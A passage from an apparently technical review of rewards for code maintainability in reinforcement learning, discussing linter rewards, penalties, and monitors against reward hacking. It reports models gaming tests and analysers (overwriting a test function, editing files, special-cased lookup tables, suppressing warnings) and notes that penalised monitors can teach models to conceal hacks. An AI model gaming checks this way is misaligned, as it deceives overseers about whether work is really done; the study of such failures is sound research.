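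REAL's detector is its main weakness as evidence on maintainability. None of the five postage programs has type hints, so all of them, including REFERENCE, would get a quality score of 0. TANGLED would get a 1 if its first line were `def postage(w: float) -> float:`, even though it would still repeat the pricing rule three times. Type hints help maintainers, but they are a small part of what makes code easy to change. The researchers also used the same detector to supply the reward and measure quality, so the 92.3 percent shows that the model learned to satisfy MyPy.

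Kadam's all-or-nothing reward builds on REAL but uses GRPO and a wider set of analyser rules. After training, maintainability findings per thousand lines fell from 26.5 to 12.9 for the 31B version of Gemma 4 and from 28.9 to 14.0 for the 26B version, though part of the drop came from picking the best of four attempts. On HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with more tests, the 31B model's score fell from 96.1 to 88.3 percent, while the 26B model's rose slightly. On contest problems newer than the models' training data, neither model's score changed measurably.

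### Linter scores as a reward

Ouyang and colleagues compared five rewards, one of which was the score of a linter (an analyser such as Pylint). They divided Pylint's overall score, which runs from 0 to 10, by 10 and gave it only to answers containing syntactically valid code. This condition excludes empty answers but not programs that do nothing. The table shows the percentage of problems solved on the first attempt, before and after training on this reward alone.

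| Model | HumanEval | MBPP | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 88.4 → 85.4 | 82.5 → 86.2 | 29.7 → 30.0 |
| Seed-Coder | 84.8 → 85.4 | 85.2 → 86.8 | 33.4 → 33.7 |
| DiffuCoder | 65.2 → 67.7 | 70.1 → 72.5 | 13.4 → 15.5 |
| Dream-Coder | 70.1 → 73.8 | 76.5 → 78.6 | 17.4 → 18.9 |

The linter reward improved 15 of the 20 results and worsened 5, counting the versions of HumanEval and MBPP with extra tests. Training on test results improved only 12. This is surprising, because the linter reward never runs the code. It may partly be because Pylint also reports real errors, such as undefined names. But most of the differences are small and come from one run per setting, so the safest conclusion is that the linter reward did little harm to correctness.

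That still contrasts notably with the result for REAL's smallest model. These models are larger, and Pylint's graded score gives a model some reward for each improvement, whereas REAL's score changes only when the last finding is gone. The results don't show which difference mattered. They also don't show whether the code became easier to change, because the study measured only correctness.

The linter reward helped Qwen2.5-Coder less when the training problems were harder. The model's HumanEval score stayed at 88.4 percent after training on easy problems but fell to 87.2 percent on medium ones and 85.4 percent on hard ones. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that on hard problems, clean-looking code is more often wrong.

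Aghadavoodi Jolfaei, Maninger and colleagues (2026) tried to make linter feedback more precise in *Domain-Adaptable Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation with Dense Rewards*. Their system uses PPO and traces each finding of Ruff, another Python linter, to the tokens that caused it. It penalizes only those tokens, whereas basic GRPO gives every token of a program the same advantage. Test results can't be traced to particular tokens, so the system spreads them evenly over all tokens of the code. The total reward is a weighted sum of linter findings, syntax checks, test results, a data-flow match with a reference solution, and a penalty for moving away from the original model.

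In TANGLED, this method could penalise the lines that set the unused flag without penalising the pricing formula. The repeated rule would be harder to penalise this way, because no single copy is wrong on its own.

Training raised the share of MBPP problems that Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B solved from 46.0 to 65.3 percent. The researchers did not train a version without the linter, so it is unknown how much of the gain came from it. They also did not measure whether the code became more maintainable. They plan to compare training with and without the linter, and to correct for a bias that program length introduces into the rewards.

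### Adding the rewards in stages

Ouyang and colleagues also tested whether it helps to introduce rewards one after another, starting with correct format, then adding valid syntax, the linter score and finally the tests. The model moved to the next reward once its recent average on the current one reached a threshold of 0.5 or 0.8. The next table compares this schedule with summing the same four rewards from the start.

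| Model | Training | HumanEval | MBPP | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder | None (original model) | 88.4 | 82.5 | 29.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | All four from the start | 87.2 | 85.7 | 30.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | In stages, threshold 0.5 | 88.4 | 85.7 | 30.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | In stages, threshold 0.8 | 90.2 | 85.7 | 30.3 |
| DiffuCoder | None (original model) | 65.2 | 70.1 | 13.4 |
| DiffuCoder | All four from the start | 57.3 | 72.5 | 6.5 |
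| DiffuCoder | In stages, threshold 0.5 | 63.4 | 71.7 | 11.4 |
| DiffuCoder | In stages, threshold 0.8 | 64.6 | 72.5 | 13.8 |

Staging made little difference for Qwen2.5-Coder. For DiffuCoder, adding up all the rewards lowered scores considerably on HumanEval and LiveCodeBench, and the stricter schedule recovered nearly all of the loss. But even with this schedule, DiffuCoder scored close to where it had started, and below the 15.5 percent it had reached on LiveCodeBench with the linter reward alone.

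Ouyang and colleagues attribute the contrast to DiffuCoder being a diffusion model, but the training settings also differed. The researchers divided rewards by the standard deviation only for the left-to-right models, and they allowed the diffusion models larger changes in each update. Either difference could have affected how the models responded to a combined reward.

This schedule puts the linter before the tests because linter scores take little compute and models learn to raise them quickly. In REAL's database tasks, which used no schedule, the quality reward also levelled off while the model was still learning to write correct queries. Training on quality first therefore risks repeating what happened with REAL's smallest model, which learned to avoid findings without solving the problems. *Option-GRPO* does the opposite, starting with simple tasks and the execution reward. It adds a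 reward for agreement among the model's answers only in the last of three phases.

Neither study compared the two orders. But with GRPO, a weighted sum with a small λ already works much like a schedule that puts tests first, applied separately to each problem. The test results account for nearly all of the advantage while some attempts at a problem fail, and the quality score accounts for all of it once every attempt passes.

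## When the maintainability score is itself optimised

A quality score is also a proxy, so a model can raise it without making the code easier to maintain, just as it can pass tests without solving the problem. Kadam found some form of gaming in every family of techniques that optimises a single automated signal, whether by training the model on it, giving it to the model as feedback or using it to choose among several programs.

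### Deleting code

Deleting code is an easy way to improve its maintainability scores. In one study that Kadam cites, effectively empty output got a Maintainability Index of 100 percent and had no code smells, which are patterns that suggest poor design. The index was high because volume, decisions and lines can only lower it. A postage function containing only `return 5` would score 91, compared with 82 for REFERENCE.

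A correctness gate gives that function no credit, since the function charges the wrong price above 1 kg. It would also have caught the empty programs that REAL's quality-only reward produced. But it does not protect code that the tests never run. Suppose REFERENCE began with two lines that reject a weight of zero or less. Its index would be 74, and deleting those lines would raise the index to 82. All five tests would still pass, because none of them uses an invalid weight. Rewarding such deletions is a bad idea, because in the CodeThread experiments changes to input checks and error handling made it more likely that the next agent would succeed only on the human version.

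Kadam cites a security experiment with a similar result. A model revised code repeatedly, and the researchers added a static-analysis gate to stop it from making the code less safe. The rate of hidden security degradation rose from 12.5 to 20.8 percent, because the analyser's rules did not detect when the model removed defensive code.

### Satisfying the analyser

A model can also remove a warning without fixing the fault behind it. In *Frustrated with Code Quality Issues?*, Wadhwa, Pradhan and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5-Turbo a Python file, a warning from the analyser CodeQL and the recommended fix, and had it write ten revisions. They kept the revisions that no longer triggered the warning. Fifteen developers reviewed 2,397 of these, covering 52 kinds of warning, and rejected 55.11 percent.

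One example is a class that extends Python's dictionary with two extra fields. CodeQL warned that a comparison of two such objects would ignore the new fields. Some revisions added a comparison that covered only the new fields. This removed the warning, but two objects with different dictionary contents can count as equal.

The rejection rate overstates how much gaming took place. Reviewers were told to reject any revision they were unsure about, and their rubric also ruled out unrelated edits such as renamed variables. GPT-3.5-Turbo is also now very old. For a training reward, it matters more that 70.64 percent of the files had at least one revision that a reviewer accepted. The model could often fix the fault, but CodeQL's result was the same for good and bad revisions, so a reward based on it would reinforce both equally. Wadhwa and colleagues also had GPT-4 grade the revisions. The developers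 had rejected 47.55 percent of those it strongly accepted.

Sometimes the warning is wrong. *CodeCureAgent* (2025) describes a Java class in which SonarQube reported a private field as unused. Following the documented advice would have broken the program, and a later version of SonarQube recognises the case as a false positive. Developers often suppress such warnings with a comment or annotation in the code. If the training software allows this, a model can raise its score by suppressing every warning, including valid ones.

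Developers usually ignore false warnings from a static analyser, which leaves their code intact, but models tend to follow them. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) calls this overcompliance. In one of its examples, overcompliance makes a server accept connections only from its own machine, a problem that appears only after deployment. The study tested four ways of guiding three models with an analyser's findings. All 12 combinations significantly raised the share of working programs without findings, by 12.3 to 48.4 percentage points. Under a separate security check, only 2 of the 12 gains were significant. The study concerns security, but the same problem would arise with maintainability if the analyser that guides a model is also used to measure whether its code improved.

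### Length and comments

Formulas and counts of findings favour short programs, while model judges tend to favour long answers. Kadam cites research on training from human preferences in which a reward for length alone reproduced most of the improvement. A reward based on a judge's maintainability rating could also end up rewarding length, and Kadam found no study of code that controls for length.

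Comments also raise the Maintainability Index, whatever they contain. If the five postage programs form one GRPO group, with the index as the quality score, adding a comment above every line of TANGLED raises its advantage from −1.84 to +0.66 and lowers LOOP's from −0.29 to −1.99, although neither program has become easier or harder to change.

This calculation shows what the formula would reinforce, not what a model has learned in practice. But some evidence suggests that a high index does not make code easier to change. Kadam cites a study in which teams of agents wrote programs with a high Maintainability Index that stopped working correctly after a requirement changed.

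### A lookup table with a good maintainability score

LOOKUP is a harder case than the empty program because it passes the visible tests and therefore the gate. It is also short, has no branches and triggers no Pylint findings, so a gated maintainability term can give it a higher score than a correct but longer solution.

Suppose a model writes four programs for the postage problem and none of them contains REFERENCE's formula. All four pass the three visible tests. The quality score is again the Maintainability Index divided by 100.

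| Program | Correct for every weight | Quality score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOOKUP | no | 0.82 | +1.25 |
| LOOKUP as an if-chain | no | 0.71 | +0.15 |
| LOOP | yes | 0.71 | +0.15 |
| TANGLED | yes | 0.54 | −1.55 |

Training reinforces LOOKUP most strongly and discourages TANGLED, although only TANGLED and LOOP compute the right price for a 2.5 kg parcel.

More tests help only if the model cannot add their answers to the table. Adding an entry for 2.5 kg would lower LOOKUP's index by less than one point. A table with all the whole-kilogram prices from 1 to 100 kg would still score about 71, level with LOOP, if it stayed on one line. With one entry per line, it would score about 34, so the index depends more on the layout than on the special-casing.

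The term may also make special-casing harder to find. The if-chain and the table return the same prices, but the table has a higher quality score, so training favours it. The if-chain's low coverage overlap might have prompted someone to inspect it, but the table's overlap is as high as REFERENCE's.

The difference in length can be much larger in real software. Codex's table of stored results was less than half as long as the real C compiler it replaced, so a quality score that favours short programs would have pushed the search further towards the table.

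Kadam likewise objects that combined rewards count a special-cased solution as correct even though it is unmaintainable. A maintainability term built from formulas or analyser findings therefore discourages untidy code but does not prevent special-casing. A model judge could recognise LOOKUP by reading it, but if the judge is used as a reward, the model being trained can optimise against it too, exploiting its known biases. Held-out tests remain the more direct remedy, because LOOKUP fails them however tidy it looks.

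### Ten techniques at equal cost

Several of these examples come from calculations or from models that received no training. Kadam's controlled re-evaluation, published in October 2026, gives better evidence of what happens when developers optimise an analyser's score. It compares ten techniques on Claude Opus 5.5, gpt-oss-120b, and the 31B and 26B versions of Gemma 4.

Six techniques leave the model's weights unchanged. They add a quality instruction to the prompt, ask for a plan first, return analyser findings to the model, have it criticise its own work, add a reviewer, or supply style guides and secure examples. Three others fine-tune the two Gemma models, and one of these techniques uses reinforcement learning. The tenth, best-of-n sampling, has the model write n programs, discards those that fail the public examples, and keeps the one with the fewest findings, weighted by importance.

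Best-of-n is the baseline because most other techniques also call the model several times. Comparing a technique that makes four calls with a single call would credit the technique with gains that come from having more attempts. Kadam therefore compared techniques at 1, 4, 8 and 16 calls. The fine-tuned models used the same selection procedure as best-of-n, so the difference between them and best-of-n shows what training adds. The budget does not include training.

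The next table shows the reinforcement-learning results for Gemma 4 31B with the all-or-nothing version of the reward. The margin is half the width of the 95 percent interval for a comparison with best-of-four, so smaller differences could easily be chance.

| Measure | Single attempt | Best of four | Reinforcement learning, best of four | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintainability findings per thousand lines | 26.52 | 19.23 | 12.93 | 2.17 |
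| Cognitive complexity per function | 9.83 | 8.86 | 8.39 | 0.92 |
| Judge's rating, 1 to 5 | 3.74 | 4.48 | 4.51 | 0.11 |
| HumanEval+ problems solved | 96.06% | 94.01% | 88.34% | 3.16 |
| Recent contest problems solved | 27.68% | 29.13% | 28.11% | 6.26 |
| DeepSWE repository tasks solved | 15.53% | 15.51% | 13.73% | 5.40 |

Findings fell by 13.59 per thousand lines compared with a single attempt. Sampling and selection account for 7.29 of that drop and training for the other 6.30, which is still a large improvement by the analyser's measure. Compared with best-of-four, complexity fell by only 0.47 and the judge's rating rose by only 0.03, both within the margin.

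The results for the smaller Gemma are slightly better. The analysers' findings fell from 28.89 to 20.65 with best-of-four and to 13.96 with reinforcement learning. Complexity again stayed within the margin of best-of-four, at 9.37 compared with 9.91. But the judge's rating rose from 4.27 to 4.44, more than the margin of 0.06, and a second judge from another company also recorded a significant gain on one of the two Gemma models. Kadam's conclusion that fine-tuning improves only the analysers' counts is therefore a little too strong, although a rise of 0.17 on a five-point scale is small compared with a one-third drop in findings.

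Returning the analyser's findings to the model produced a clearer difference between the analyser's results and the judge's ratings. On Gemma 4 31B, this loop reduced findings to 10.19 per thousand lines, fewer than reinforcement learning did, but the judge's rating was only 3.94. The loop's ratings were 0.17 to 0.54 lower than best-of-four's on all four models. On the smaller Gemma, the loop's rating of 3.84 was also lower than the 3.96 for a single attempt.

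### Whether the score cost correctness

After reinforcement learning, the larger Gemma's score on HumanEval+ fell from 96.06 to 88.34 percent, which looks serious because its failure rate nearly tripled. The maintainability reward is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Self-refinement, which uses no analyser, lowered the same model's score even further, to 84.98 percent, and reinforcement learning raised the smaller Gemma's score from 89.16 to 92.85 percent, although that gain is within the margin.

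Kadam suggests two other explanations. The models may have seen HumanEval+ problems in training, or a model that already solves 96 percent of them may have more room to fall than to rise. Both fit the results on programming contests held after 1 July 2026, which none of the four models could have seen in training. No technique changed any model's correctness there by more than the margin. A loss as large as the one on HumanEval+ would have been detectable, but a loss of a few points would not.

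As best-of-n drew more samples, findings kept falling, but both Gemma models solved fewer HumanEval+ problems. Selection can cause this without any change to the model, because choosing the tidiest of many passing programs can favour the same shortcuts that training rewards. Suppose a model writes a special-cased program in 2 percent of its attempts, and that program always passes the public examples and has the fewest findings. The best of four attempts would be that program 7.8 percent of the time, and the best of sixteen 27.6 percent.

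### Sixty-six techniques against best-of-n

Kadam also ran a wider comparison of 66 published techniques, all on Gemma 4 31B. The main measure was the Pylint score for techniques aimed at readability or maintainability, a test-based score for those aimed at security, and a count of processor instructions for those aimed at efficiency.

Only one technique, CodeChain, beat best-of-n by more than the 95 percent interval. Of the others, 22 were significantly worse and 43 were not significantly different. Chance alone would produce one or two such wins on average in 66 comparisons, so CodeChain's result is weak evidence. Compared with a single attempt, 51 of the 66 improved on every target measure, though many of those differences may also be due to chance.

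This is a poor result for techniques that need elaborate prompts, reviewers or training, but it does not rule out improving code quality. Best-of-n also optimises quality, since it selects programs with few Pylint, security and dependency findings. This gave it an advantage in the maintainability comparison, which used Pylint's score. Only 15 of the 66 techniques target readability or maintainability. Thirteen of those scored higher on Pylint than a single attempt, by at most 1.35 points out of 10.

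The 29 security techniques show more directly how a detector's score can mislead. Compared with best-of-n, 23 of them produced code with fewer warnings from a rule-based detector, but only 6 did better on tests that require a program to be both secure and functional.

### What people thought of the code

The best reason to think that a maintainability reward teaches a model more than how to score well on an analyser comes from Robeyns and Aitchison's experiment, in which people who did not know which model had written the code preferred the quality-trained version. A model that had only learned to exploit the analyser would be unlikely to win that comparison so clearly.

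Kadam's human ratings are less encouraging. Code from the models trained with reinforcement learning scored only 0.07 points higher than code from best-of-n on a five-point scale, with a margin of error of about 0.26. Training had removed a third of the findings that best-of-four left, and across all the rated programs, those with fewer findings had much higher ratings. The ratings may have barely changed because the easiest findings to remove matter least to a reader, although the margin of error leaves room for a gain of up to about 0.3 points.

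The two results are compatible because the comparisons differ. Robeyns and Aitchison compared a model trained for quality with one trained without that reward. Kadam compared a trained model with an untrained one after an analyser had picked the best of four programs from each. If selection has already removed unused imports and similar faults, training has less to improve. Training may still be worthwhile for a developer who wants good code from a single call, a benefit the four-call results do not measure.

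The pessimistic reading is therefore too strong, but the human preference result does not refute the lookup-table objection. People can prefer code without unused variables even if the same reward would score LOOKUP above LOOP. Neither study asked people to modify the code, which would have been a better test of maintainability.

Kadam's study has several limits. Kadam was the only author and, with colleagues, provided all the human ratings. SonarQube counted the findings but also took in reports from Pylint, the tool that guided the selection and the feedback loop. The maintainability scores include programs that failed their tests, so a short, broken program could make a technique look better than it was. The study measured these effects mainly on single functions, where the duplication and overgrown functions of a large project have little chance to develop.

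The fine-tuning results come from only two fairly small open-weight models. With one attempt per problem, the 31B Gemma solved 27.68 percent of the recent contest problems, compared with 69.82 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. A stronger model might write better code under the same reward, or it might find more ways to satisfy the analyser. Kadam's experiments cannot show which.

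## Restraints outside the reward score: policy penalties, monitors and feedback to the agent

A maintainability term gives the model one more score to optimise. Developers can also restrain a model without scoring its code quality in the reward. During training, they can penalise it for diverging from an earlier version of itself or use a monitor to look for reward hacks. They can also give an agent measurements of its code while it works, without changing the training.

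### The KL penalty

The penalty β × D in GRPO's objective uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

D = average of ln(π(y) / π_ref(y)) over the programs y that the model writes

The effective reward for program y is its reward minus β × ln(π(y) / π_ref(y)), where π(y) is the probability that the model in training writes y, and π_ref(y) is the probability that the reference model does.

Suppose the reference model writes LOOKUP once in 1,000 attempts. Once training has made LOOKUP a hundred times as common, the penalty reduces its reward by β × ln 100, or about 4.6β. The penalty depends only on how much more common a program has become, so it slows the hack's spread without having to identify it as a hack. A correct solution that started out equally rare would receive the same penalty once it became equally common.

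*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) gives the formula for the model that best balances reward against this penalty:

π*(y) is proportional to π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β)

Programs with equal rewards therefore keep the relative frequencies they had in the reference model. REFERENCE and TANGLED both pass the tests, so if the reference model writes REFERENCE twice as often as TANGLED, the trained model does too. With the penalty, the trained model's passing code is no more or less tidy than the reference model's.

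The penalty works less well on hard problems. Suppose LOOKUP is the only program that passes, with a reward of 1, and all others earn 0. The formula then gives:

| Weight β | Share of LOOKUP after training |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.7% |
| 0.2 | 13% |
| 0.1 | 96% |
| 0.04 | nearly 100% |

The last row uses DeepSeekMath's β, and DeepSeek-R1 used a far smaller one. These figures omit GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which rescales the rewards, but they show how sharply the result depends on β. A penalty strong enough to keep LOOKUP rare would also suppress a rare correct solution. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) explains that the penalty guarantees hacking will be rare only if the reference model rarely hacks and the trained model stays close to it.

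If the reward includes a maintainability term, β also affects how strongly that term favours tidy code. REFERENCE's quality score is 0.28 higher than TANGLED's. By the formula, with a quality weight λ of 0.1 and a β of 0.04, the term doubles the odds of REFERENCE over TANGLED, since e^(0.1 × 0.28 / 0.04) is about 2. With DeepSeek-R1's β of 0.001, it multiplies the odds by more than a trillion, leaving TANGLED with almost no probability.

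### The occupancy-measure penalty

*Correlated Proxies* proposes a different penalty that comes with a guarantee. It calls a proxy reward r-correlated if the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of r, greater than 0, over the behaviour of a base policy, such as the model before training. Reward hacking occurs if optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was under the base policy. The paper proves that

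gain in true reward / σ_true ≥ (1/r) × (gain in proxy reward / σ_proxy − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

The two σ's are the standard deviations of the rewards under the base policy. Like KL, the χ² divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the base policy, but it penalises rare behaviour much more heavily.

Suppose a base model, on one problem, writes a correct program 40 percent of the time, LOOKUP 10 percent and a failing program 50 percent. The true reward is 1 for a correct program and 0 otherwise, while the test reward is also 1 for LOOKUP. The correlation between the two rewards is then 0.82. The table compares three policies that pass the tests every time.

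| New policy | KL | χ² | Guaranteed change in true reward | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% correct, 20% LOOKUP | 0.69 | 1.0 | at least +0.25 | +0.40 |
| Always correct | 0.92 | 1.5 | at least +0.18 | +0.60 |
| Always LOOKUP | 2.30 | 9.0 | at least −0.44 | −0.40 |

Both penalties are highest for the policy that always hacks. But both are higher for the policy that is always correct than for the 80/20 mixture, because giving up LOOKUP counts as moving away from the base model.

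The guarantee holds only if the new policy is limited to things the base policy sometimes does and the correlation holds for the base policy's behaviour. To calculate the bound, developers also need to know r, which requires measuring the true reward on a sample, for example by having maintainers review some programs. Even then, the paper proves that in some cases no policy can raise the bound above zero, although a better policy exists.

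The paper also recommends comparing policies by their occupancy measures, which record how often a policy reaches each situation and what it does there, instead of only by the choices they make in a given situation. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gives slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step makes almost the same choices but leads to dangerous glucose levels. The two comparisons are equivalent for a language model that writes one answer to one prompt, but the paper predicts that they will differ for agents that use tools over many turns.

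The next table shows the median true reward in two of the paper's five environments.

| Training | Insulin simulator (thousands) | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| Proxy reward, no penalty | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| KL penalty on choices | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| χ² penalty on choices | −74.8 | 16.94 |
| χ² penalty on occupancy | −47.6 | equivalent to the row above |

Each of these penalties prevented most of the damage, but only the occupancy penalty improved on the base policy in the insulin simulator. For the language model, the difference between KL and χ² is no larger than the variation between runs. The figures are for the best penalty weight in each case, which developers could not identify without the true reward. None of the five environments involved programming.

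### Monitors during training

A monitor checks for hacks directly, so it can treat LOOKUP differently from an equally rare correct solution. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on 992 LeetCode problems. The model's average success rate on them was 20 percent before training. The prompt named run_tests() as the function that would check the answer, and a program could replace the real tests by defining its own function with that name. A program received a reward of 3.0 for passing and 0.5 for compiling.

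The researchers repeated each experiment with ten random seeds. They counted a run as reward hacking if hacks came to outnumber correct answers or correctness collapsed. Without a monitor, all ten runs met this definition, even though every run included a KL penalty (β = 0.001).

Wong and colleagues then subtracted 3.0 from the reward of any program that a monitor flagged, but most runs still ended in hacking. One monitor was a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, which they trained on unrelated examples of deception. The other was a model judge, whose prompt described reward hacking in general but not this loophole. The probe classified 76 percent of test examples correctly, and the judge 86 percent.

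The researchers also simulated monitors by randomly flipping some of the correct labels. At 70 or 90 percent accuracy, these did at least as well as real monitors of the same or higher accuracy. A real monitor's errors follow patterns, and penalising what it detects can teach a model to conceal its hacks.

Accuracy still matters, because it determines whether hacking pays. Wong and colleagues compare the average rewards under a simulated monitor with 90 percent accuracy, for a model that solves 35 percent of the problems it attempts honestly:

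hack: 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.80

honest attempt: 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25

If the model solves a share s of the problems, the same calculation shows that solving them honestly earns more reward than hacking only when the monitor's accuracy is above 1 − s/2. That threshold is 82.5 percent here but 90 percent if the model solves only a fifth of the problems, so harder problems require a more accurate monitor. Even without a monitor, hacking was less common on easier problems. When the model could solve 49 percent of the training problems at the start, it hacked in six of ten runs, compared with all ten on the hard set.

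### Penalising or discarding flagged programs

Developers can also discard flagged programs, a method called screening, so that these programs do not affect the update. Take a group of sixteen programs in which four are correct, four are hacks and eight fail. If the monitor catches every hack, the advantages are:

| Treatment of hacks | Correct programs | Hacks | Failed programs |
|---|---|---|---|
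| No monitor | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| Penalty of 3.0 | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Screening | +1.41 | none | −0.71 |

A penalty makes the hacks less likely, while screening only stops training from reinforcing them. In Wong and colleagues' experiments, four of ten runs still resulted in hacking when screening used the correct labels. Screening removed every successful hack but kept correct programs that also replaced the tests, so training continued to reinforce replacing them. Screening with a more sensitive monitor, which also catches many of these attempts, should work better. The researchers recommend screening when the monitor is a probe, but they found no benefit from it when the monitor is a judge.

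Penalties can do substantial harm when the monitor raises a false alarm. Suppose all sixteen programs in a group are honest and pass, but the monitor wrongly flags one. GRPO gives that program an advantage of −3.87 however small the penalty is, because the penalty's size cancels out, just as the quality weight λ does when every program passes.

Heavier penalties suppressed hacking better, but under the heaviest, which rose with the monitor's score and could reach twice the test reward, 40 percent of runs collapsed into useless answers, such as functions that returned their input. Wong and colleagues conclude that no method removed hacking completely without hurting performance. GLM 5.1 and Qwen3 235B were almost equally accurate as judges on test examples, but the model trained with GLM 5.1, the stronger judge, solved 19.4 percent of held-out problems, compared with 12.7 percent for the model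 trained with Qwen3 235B.

*hacktrace* (2026) reports better results with a monitor fitted to the internal states of the model being trained. Under ordinary GRPO, 95.9 percent of Qwen3-14B's passing programs cheated. A penalty of up to ten times the test reward cut this to 4.0 percent, while 37.6 percent of attempts passed without cheating. In experiments with a smaller model, monitoring added less than a second to a training step of about 107 seconds. Weak penalties again failed to suppress the cheating.

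These experiments concern exploits, not untidy code. A developer could also ask a judge to flag TANGLED, but subtracting points for that verdict would add a maintainability penalty to the reward. It would carry the same risk as other maintainability terms that the model learns to avoid the flag without writing more maintainable code.

### Inoculation prompting

In inoculation prompting, developers use training prompts that instruct the model to exploit the loophole, then remove that instruction before the model goes into use. They hope the model learns to hack only when asked to, not as a general habit.

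Khalifa and colleagues compared inoculation prompting with penalties in their number-puzzle environment, where models could cheat by editing files. Both methods brought hacking below 20 percent. Inoculation prompting did so faster, but the model's real success rate fell early in training and only partly recovered, whereas with penalties it kept improving.

Developers need a detector that works throughout training to apply a penalty, and they must already know about a loophole to write an inoculation prompt for it. They could in principle use the prompt to tell a model that special-cased answers are acceptable for this exercise, but the experiment tested only file tampering, so the prompt's effect on programs like LOOKUP is unknown.

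### Feedback while the agent works

The third approach gives the agent feedback without changing the model's parameters. In *Metrics-in-the-Loop*, Chapados, Gagné and Dziri (2026) measured the functions that an agent had just changed and added a short report to its context before its next turn. A complexity report listed functions with a cyclomatic complexity above 6. A coverage report listed functions with changed lines that the agent's own tests did not run, and the target was zero such lines.

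A message after every change might improve the code regardless of the measurements in it. The researchers therefore compared the reports with a reminder that gave the same general advice, such as simplifying nested conditions and splitting up responsibilities, but no measurements. They also ran agents without any messages.

The study tested four models on three Python benchmarks. It used 25 libraries from Commit0, which has agents rebuild libraries from specifications; 35 problems from SlopCodeBench, in which agents repeatedly extend their own programs; and 35 tasks from SWE-EVO, in which agents update existing projects to the next release.

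The next table compares the complexity report with the reminder. Erosion is again the share of a program's complexity that sits in overloaded functions.

| Benchmark | Model | Erosion with reminder | Change in erosion | Change in held-out tests passed (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SlopCodeBench | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.430 | −0.428 | +1.9 |
| SlopCodeBench | GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.530 | −0.529 | −1.4 |
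| SlopCodeBench | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.046 | −0.045 | +1.5 |
| SlopCodeBench | GPT-6 Luna | 0.696 | −0.692 | 0.0 |
| Commit0 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.251 | −0.123 | +2.7 |
| Commit0 | GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.231 | −0.120 | +1.4 |
| Commit0 | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.122 | −0.070 | −2.7 |
| Commit0 | GPT-6 Luna | 0.311 | −0.266 | −0.4 |

On SlopCodeBench, the report removed nearly all the erosion that the reminder left. Every change in erosion in the table is statistically significant, and none of the changes in correctness is. On SWE-EVO, most of the code already existed, so the changes in erosion were tiny, and they were clear for only two of the four models.

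The reminder explains part of the improvement over ordinary runs. On SlopCodeBench, the reminder alone lowered Claude Haiku 5.5's erosion by 0.383, and adding the complexity report lowered it by only another 0.045. The coverage report did not reduce erosion, and on SlopCodeBench it increased erosion for the other three models.

The two reports together may have reduced correctness. On SlopCodeBench, the average change was −1.7 points, with an interval from −3.6 to +0.1, and a second analysis found a small but significant loss. There was no sign of a loss with the complexity report alone.

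### Simpler code or smaller pieces

Agents can satisfy the complexity report by splitting functions without simplifying their logic. For example, a function with 15 decisions has a complexity of 16. If an agent splits it into three functions with five decisions each, all three have a complexity of 6, which meets the limit. Erosion falls to zero, but the program still contains all 15 decisions.

Chapados and colleagues checked for this by recalculating erosion as if every function called from only one place were still part of its caller. On SlopCodeBench, only 8 to 18 percent of the reduction in erosion remained for the three models with substantial erosion, so most of the reduction depended on how the agents had divided the code into functions. But the agents also simplified some of the logic, and the total number of branches fell by 14 to 21 percent for these models. On Commit0, the number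 of branches changed by less than 4 percent for DeepSeek and GLM.

Splitting code can be worthwhile if each part has a clear purpose. The researchers examined 20 of the largest reductions and judged that 17 split the code into named concepts that could be tested separately. This is encouraging, but the sample is small and no maintainer tried to modify the code.

Although erosion fell, agents on SlopCodeBench that built on their own simpler code for up to eight steps did not pass measurably more held-out tests at the end. This fits Orlanski and colleagues' finding that erosion barely predicts success on the next step. Chapados and colleagues expect a benefit in much larger programs, which their benchmarks could not test.

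Feedback of this kind doesn't create training pressure on the agent to game the metric. If an agent satisfies the report by adding meaningless helper functions, its parameters don't change, so it is no more likely to do so in the next project. It can still satisfy the report superficially within a single run. Kadam's experiments showed that returning an analyser's findings to a model can lead to code with fewer findings but a lower rating from a judge. The training pressure would return if developers rewarded agents for clearing the reports.

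### What each restraint catches and costs

The postage programs show how little the three approaches overlap.

| Restraint | Special-casing (LOOKUP) | Untidiness (TANGLED) | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL or occupancy penalty | Slows it if the original model rarely does it | Keeps it about as common as before | Slows useful learning too |
| Hack monitor in training | Discourages it if the monitor recognises it | No effect unless the monitor also rates quality | False alarms and extra model calls |
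| Inoculation prompt | Untested | Untested | Possible loss of real success |
| Complexity and coverage reports | No warning | Warns about untested lines, not repetition | Little for complexity, sometimes a lot for coverage |

LOOKUP would not appear in either report, and TANGLED's complexity is also below the limit. The coverage report would list TANGLED's last lines as untested, but the agent could add a test for them. TANGLED would pass that test and still contain three copies of the pricing rule.

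The messages make up around 1 percent or less of the tokens an agent processes. Producing the coverage report also requires rerunning the agent's tests after every change. This took less than 1 percent of the model's running time on Commit0 but 33 to 44 percent on SlopCodeBench, where the agents' tests were slower. A duplication count would need no test runs and could catch TANGLED's main fault. Chapados and colleagues note that the same loop could report other measurements, but they tested only complexity and coverage.
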